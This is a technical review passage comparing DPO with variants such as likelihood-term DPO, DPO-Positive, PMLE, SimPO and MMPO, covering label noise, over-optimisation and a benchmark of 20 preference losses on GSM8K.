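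Wrong labels could also explain the decline in performance, so Gao, Li and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still declined. This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but a smaller share could have been. If a quarter were wrong, flipping all of them would have introduced more errors than it corrected. The researchers did not test whether the same pairs also hurt fine-tuning on chosen responses.

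### Flipped labels

When a label is wrong, fine-tuning on chosen responses imitates a slightly worse response, while DPO pushes the worse response's probability up and the better one's down. Suppose judges would score the better responses 7 out of 10 on average and the worse ones 6. If 30% of labels are wrong, the responses that fine-tuning imitates still average 6.7. In DPO, the wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, leaving only 40% of the original push toward the better responses before the pairs are weighted. Mislabelled pairs also tend to receive large weights, which reduces that push further.

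With unlimited data, random errors shrink the effect of training without reversing it. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive how DPO's optimum shifts. If judges prefer a response with probability $p$ and a share ε of labels flips at random, the recorded preference rate is

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$$

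and DPO's optimal margin is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. In the example with A and B, flipping 20% of labels lowers the preference for A from 75% to 65%. DPO at β = 1 then gives A a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.75, and fine-tuning on chosen responses gives it 0.575 instead of 0.625. Both lose 40% of their gain.

Real datasets are finite, so DPO can fit individual labelling errors. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the effect of such errors on TL;DR and the Anthropic helpfulness data. A 770-million-parameter T5 model generated the pairs, and a much larger reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results. Below 30% noise, a ten-point increase in noise lowered DPO's win rate against the SFT model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still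 beat the SFT model at 45% noise but lost to it at 50%.

At 50%, the labels contain no information, and the chosen responses are a random half of the SFT model's own output. Fine-tuning on them should leave the model roughly unchanged, so it would probably have avoided the damage that made the DPO model lose to the SFT model. The researchers did not test this.

Newer work finds similar sensitivity. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that preference accuracy on the Anthropic dialogues fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback with 10% of the labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the original labels. With 30% flipped, it won 34.5%. A model trained on flipped labels with the paper's own method,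 which adjusts for suspect labels, won 53% to 55% of comparisons against the same baseline.

One possible reason is that the original labels also contain many errors, as the low agreement between labelers suggests. *RLTHF* (2025) tested this by reversing the labels that conflicted with a reward model's rankings, about 25% of them in the Anthropic dialogues and 20% in TL;DR. DPO's win rate against the SFT model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on the dialogues, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. Some of the gain may have come from making the labels more consistent with a single score rather than from correcting mistakes.

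Stronger regularisation is a less reliable remedy. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising β did not help and sometimes hurt. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR and the Anthropic dialogues with 20% to 40% of labels flipped, then used GPT-5.1 to compare each method's responses with those of DPO trained on the same labels. IPO and a version of DPO that softens every label equally both lost to plain DPO at every noise level. Methods that treat suspect pairs differently did better. Their own method, which learns a weight for each pair, won 61.6% of comparisons with DPO on TL;DR at 20% noise and lost about 14%. In that setting, it gave flipped pairs an average weight of 0.33 and unflipped pairs 0.72, but on the dialogues at 40% noise the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.52.

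Random flips may be easier to handle than real mistakes, which tend to follow a pattern. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small language models to write demonstrations and judge comparisons for larger ones, on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. SFT on the faulty demonstrations still produced models better than the small ones that wrote them. Several rounds of DPO with the faulty comparisons then added little or nothing, although DPO helped on the mathematics problems when a perfect judge supplied the labels. The model being trained generated the responses that were compared, so unfamiliar data cannot explain the failure.

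Here a larger β prevented deterioration but kept the model too close to its faulty starting point to improve much. Ye and colleagues therefore used the faulty comparisons to choose training data instead. They had a judge compare each demonstration with a response written by a model, kept whichever one the judge preferred, and trained a new model on the resulting dataset by maximum likelihood. This is a form of fine-tuning on chosen responses, and it beat DPO on all three kinds of task. It also beat DPO when people working under time pressure supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model. However, the two methods learned from different pairs. DPO compared two of the model's own responses, whereas the other method's pairs always included the original demonstration, which it could keep.

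## Does adding a likelihood term or an explicit KL penalty repair DPO?

Each explanation for DPO's weaker results can be tested by trying the remedy it suggests. If DPO does worse because the chosen responses become less likely, adding a term that keeps them likely should help. A KL penalty computed on the model's own responses should help if the problem is that DPO's loss never measures the divergence there. Researchers have tried both, and have also tried removing the reference model.

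### DPO with a likelihood term

The simplest remedy adds the loss for fine-tuning on chosen responses to the DPO loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens and α sets the strength of the new term. If $w$ is the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, training now raises the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of $\beta w+\alpha/|y_w|$ and lowers the rejected one's with a strength of $\beta w$. For a 200-token response with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the upward push is only 10% stronger than the downward one at the start. It is twice as strong when the margin reaches 3, and more than eight times as strong at a margin of 5. The term matters most late in training, after DPO's own gradient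 has faded.

Pang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with wrong ones to make up to ten pairs per problem. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training on these pairs.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
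|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses, then DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Plain DPO did worse than fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, and running DPO after that fine-tuning lost about five points. DPO with the likelihood term did about eight points better than fine-tuning. Likelihood training before DPO did not have the same effect as including the term during DPO.

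The log-probabilities fit the displacement explanation. The chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO, especially when training started from the fine-tuned model, but more likely with the likelihood term. Fine-tuning alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, so the rejected responses were useful too. But Pang and colleagues describe a search over α and β and no separate search for plain DPO, which might have done better with other settings.

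Adding the likelihood term lowered performance in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), which used a multi-turn version of DPO for mathematics, also trained over several rounds. Earlier fine-tuning cannot be the whole reason this result differs from that of Pang and colleagues. The best math-agent model had been through three epochs of SFT before DPO, which might have made more likelihood training unnecessary, but Pang and colleagues' model gained just as much from the term when it started from a fine-tuned checkpoint.

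Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tested the term on two datasets with a small Qwen 2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters). It helped modestly on GSM8K, where plain DPO had lowered accuracy from 44.3% after SFT to 35.4%. It did not help consistently on the second dataset, 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The paper calls this second task summarisation, but UltraFeedback consists mostly of general instructions.

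If the displacement account is right, we would expect mathematics and chat to differ. An open-ended request has far more good answers than a mathematics problem, so when a chosen response loses probability, that probability is more likely to move to another good answer. Jian and colleagues' GSM8K pairs were also of the riskiest kind, because a stronger 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had written the correct solutions.

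The paper's own method applies the likelihood loss as a constraint, adding a penalty when the model's loss on the SFT data rises above the lowest value reachable at that point in training. The method reached 49.3% on GSM8K, but the constraint may not be the only reason, because the method also used a higher learning rate than the DPO baseline and trained a small set of added parameters alongside the main weights.

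### Why the term should limit over-optimisation

Pang and colleagues justify the likelihood term by experiment. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a cautious approach to uncertain rewards. Many reward functions can fit a finite set of labels, and a model trained on any one of them may exploit that function's errors. They therefore look for the best model under an adversarial reward function, which fits the labels well but scores the model as little above some baseline responses as possible.

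The link to likelihood takes a few lines. For a given reward $r$, the highest value of the RLHF objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$, with $Z(x)$ as in the derivation of DPO. The promised improvement over the baseline responses is then

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{baseline}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Replacing the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels the unknown sum and leaves

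$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{baseline}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Apart from a constant, this is the maximum-likelihood loss on the baseline responses. The term that fits the labels is the DPO loss, so the cautious objective is a weighted sum of the two losses. If the baseline responses are the chosen ones, this objective is DPO with a likelihood term.

Liu and colleagues prove that a model trained this way falls short of any comparison model by at most roughly

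$$C^2\sqrt{\frac{N_{\mathcal R}}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of preference pairs, $N_{\mathcal R}$ measures how complex the possible reward functions are, and $C$ measures how well the data cover the comparison model's responses. Halving the bound takes four times as many pairs. This guarantee improves on Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO because it requires coverage only for the comparison model, rather than for every model that training could produce.

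Liu and colleagues also explain that tuning β can't replace the likelihood term, because β and the reference model only rescale each pair's gradient in DPO, while the likelihood term changes its direction. In tests based on two Zephyr recipes, DPO with the added term beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to multi-turn questions.

Despite the proof, a likelihood term can fail if its coefficient is too small. In the earlier example with the politeness parameter, DPO on a single pair moved nearly all the probability to an unseen, fawning response. At β = 0.1, adding the chosen response's full negative log-likelihood with a coefficient of 1 prevents this, leaving the polite response with 78% of the probability and the fawning one with 13%. But if the term is divided by length, α = 1 gives a 200-token response a coefficient of only 0.005, and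 the fawning response again gets nearly all the probability. Real training stops long before such an optimum, and in Pang and colleagues' runs the divided term was strong enough to keep the likelihood of the chosen solutions from falling.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, adds a one-sided penalty to DPO. The penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, and it reduces the margin in proportion to the drop in log-probability. The earlier update lowered the chosen response's log-probability from −60 to −62 and the rejected one's from −65 to −75, which gives a DPO margin of 0.8 at β = 0.1. With a penalty coefficient of 5, DPO-Positive subtracts 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.0, which makes the margin −0.2, so the same update now increases the loss. Unlike the likelihood term, this penalty does not push the chosen response's probability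 above its reference level.

### Stable chosen responses do not guarantee a good model

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, examined what else changes in a model when a likelihood term keeps the probability of the chosen responses from falling. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model eight times on 549 pairs about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens, plus a likelihood term with a coefficient of 0.5. In 378 of the pairs, the chosen response is a long analysis and the rejected one is a shortened copy without its figures and dates.

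The term appeared to work as intended, since the chosen responses ended about as likely as under the reference model. Over 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. Their probability per token fell by a factor of about a million in the 4-bit model used for training, or a few hundred when Yuan applied the same changes to the unquantised weights.

The model's other skills fared very differently.

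| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Assigning a query to one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

On the last task, the correct answer is a bare label, but no preference pair contained one. The model began to invent labels from the wording of the query, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These invalid answers peaked at 20% partway through training and then fell to 11%, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, to 26%.

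Yuan ran no control without the likelihood term, so the term may have prevented worse damage or done nothing for these tasks. The study does show that checking the log-probability of the chosen responses is not enough to tell whether training has damaged a model. The likelihood term protects the text it trains on, but the results on three short tasks show that this protection need not extend to other text.

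SquaredPO instead resists displacement by changing the divergence in the RLHF objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* compares it with DPO on TL;DR, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.01. DPO won 51.8% of comparisons against the starting model after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

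SquaredPO thus prevented most of the late decline but did not exceed DPO's result after one epoch. On this dataset, stopping DPO early would have worked equally well. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, by contrast, the likelihood term raised accuracy far above anything they obtained with plain DPO.

### A KL penalty on the model's own responses

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) proposes preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE), which removes the reference model from the preference loss and puts it in a separate KL penalty. The two losses are

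$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PMLE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The likelihood in PMLE is that of the preference labels, as in DPO. In DPO, β converts preferences into probabilities. PMLE uses γ for this, and its β weights a penalty on an actual KL divergence, estimated from responses the model generates during training. PMLE therefore lacks DPO's convenience of training only on stored responses.

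Removing the reference ratio also changes what the model learns. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time but the reference model writes A only 10% of the time. DPO at β = 1 multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9 by 3, which gives A a probability of 25%. PMLE at γ = 1 with no KL penalty gives A a probability of 75%, regardless of the reference model. Adding the penalty pulls that probability towards 10%.

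PMLE addresses the problem of models that fit the labels but still give the rejected response a higher probability. In the earlier example, where the two log-probabilities moved from −50 and −40 to −48 and −42, DPO counted the pair as correctly ordered, whereas PMLE counts it as wrong until the chosen response is more likely. But log-probabilities fall with length, so a long chosen response can start with a much lower log-probability than a short rejected one for reasons unrelated to quality.

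*Beyond RLHF* tests PMLE on TL;DR with two Pythia models and three random seeds. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries with human-written ones. The table also includes four methods that use a reward model.

| Method | Reward model | 2.8B win rate | 2.8B KL | 6.9B win rate | 6.9B KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 47.3% | 64.4 | 55.6% | 54.5 |
| PMLE | No | 49.1% | 31.4 | 59.0% | 24.2 |
| REBEL | Yes | 71.0% | 25.7 | 82.5% | 29.8 |
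| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8% | 28.4 | 83.9% | 29.1 |
| RLHF | Yes | 72.0% | 24.9 | 82.0% | 24.4 |
| RLHF with an entropy bonus | Yes | 73.0% | 25.9 | 84.0% | 24.1 |

PMLE ended with about half of DPO's KL divergence at both model sizes. At 2.8 billion parameters, PMLE led DPO in win rate by 1.8 points, which is close to the variation between seeds, and the trained reward model scored DPO's summaries higher. At 6.9 billion, PMLE led by 3.4 points, which is well outside the seed variation.

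Even the larger gain is much smaller than the gains from methods that use a reward model. At 6.9 billion parameters, PMLE and RLHF ended at almost the same KL divergence, 24.2 and 24.4, yet RLHF's win rate was 23 points higher. The distance a model moves from its reference therefore cannot explain most of the gap between DPO and RLHF in this experiment, and what the model learns must matter more. Results from preference distillation support this conclusion. The method uses PMLE's loss but replaces each recorded label with a reward model's estimate of the probability of a win, and it scored about 25 points above PMLE at both sizes.

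PMLE's advantage over DPO is hard to attribute because PMLE both drops the reference ratio and adds a KL penalty, and either change could have helped. The comparison omits Song and colleagues' version of DPO, which would separate the two effects because it keeps the ratio and adds a KL penalty on the model's own responses. A larger β might also have reduced DPO's divergence.

The theory in *Beyond RLHF* does not settle this either. It assumes an ideal model whose probabilities determine the preferences, with judges choosing between two responses in proportion to that model's probabilities raised to the power γ. With $n$ pairs, PMLE's divergence from the ideal model is then at most of the order of

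$$\frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce and $C$ measures coverage. But the proof sets the KL coefficient to zero. It supports the preference part of the loss and says nothing about whether the penalty helps.

PMLE did better on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.2%, against 44.7% for DPO and 29.6% before training. The lead was smaller without length control (50.4% against 43.9%), so longer answers do not explain it. On Arena-Hard the lead shrank to 46.5% against 45.1%, and on MT-Bench the two were level. The large advantage that reward models had in summarisation also disappeared, so it does not hold in general. Preference distillation scored slightly higher than PMLE on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (54.5%) but lower on Arena-Hard (41.9%).

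### Losses without a reference model

Several losses drop the reference model and add no KL penalty in its place, which also saves memory. ORPO combines the likelihood loss on the chosen response with a term that compares the odds of the two responses. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO, unrelated to the constrained method with the same abbreviation) adds a likelihood term to a DPO loss without the reference ratio. SimPO has no likelihood term. It compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a target margin γ:

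$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

With no reference model, only the training settings and any likelihood term limit how far the model moves.

MMPO, the loss in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, looks like another member of this family and turns out to be something simpler. It gives each response a score $s$, which is its log-probability plus a number that training does not change. The code printed in the paper then adds two terms:

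$$-\log\big(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\big)-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

Since $\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ equals $s_w-\log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, the sum is exactly $-s_w$. The rejected response cancels out, leaving fine-tuning on chosen responses. The paper reports that MMPO is more stable than DPO and SimPO when β changes. This follows from the algebra, because β affects only the constant part of the score.

The paper's other results are therefore evidence about likelihood training. The experiments used UltraFeedback and a smaller set of pairs, with models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. MMPO's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were competitive with or better than those of DPO and SimPO, and MMPO preserved general abilities better. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses nearly matched DPO. However, the DPO baseline may have been weak, because the researchers chose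 its settings by how accurately it ranked held-out pairs, which is a poor guide to the quality of a model's responses.

### Twenty losses under the same conditions

Most of these papers compare a new loss with DPO using their own data and settings. In March 2026, Li compared 20 losses, including plain DPO, in a single codebase. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model five times with each loss on pairs of the model's own GSM8K answers. The table shows selected results.

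| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.4% | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons against DPO, about one p-value below 0.05 would be expected by chance alone. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.0026. At that threshold, no loss function did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse. A less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, gave the same result.

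The two highest-scoring losses both favor a high probability for the chosen response, which is mild evidence that a likelihood term helps. Li's table describes DPOP (DPO-Positive) as a form of preference weighting, so the implementation may differ from the original. CPO, which also has a likelihood term in its original form, gained less than two points. In Li's main comparison, SFT on the dataset's reference solutions scored 54.4%, slightly more than ORPO. The SFT model learned from different responses, but none of the preference losses beat it on this task.

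A non-significant result here is weak evidence that a loss has no benefit. Li states that five runs per loss give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, but at the corrected threshold, a standard calculation gives a detectable gain of about 3.3 times the run-to-run standard deviation, or seven to eight points for losses that vary as much as DPO did. A real improvement of four points would usually not reach significance, as ORPO's did not. The run-to-run variation is also uncertain, because a bug kept the random seed from changing the order of the data, and 12 of the 20 losses therefore finished with identical training losses in all five runs.

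SimPO's failure is stronger evidence against its settings than against reference-free training. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so with these settings a pair's weight falls to 1% of its initial value only when the gap between the two responses reaches about 56 nats per token, compared with 2.4 in the SimPO runs on UltraFeedback described earlier. The weight therefore barely shrinks as the responses separate. Even so, SimPO had the highest score of the methods tested at 7 billion parameters, 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, so the ranking at 1.5 billion did not hold at the larger size.

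It also does not carry over to other mathematics problems. On MATH, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other. The experiment makes it unlikely that any of these losses, with default settings, gives a small model a very large advantage on GSM8K. It has little bearing on summarisation or helpfulness, where a judge compares open-ended responses instead of a program checking the answer.

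Li's runs were also short. The settings imply about 150 updates of eight examples each, whereas Pang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 updates of sixteen. DPO's decline on TL;DR appeared only in the second epoch. A loss designed to prevent late deterioration has little chance to show an advantage if training ends before then.
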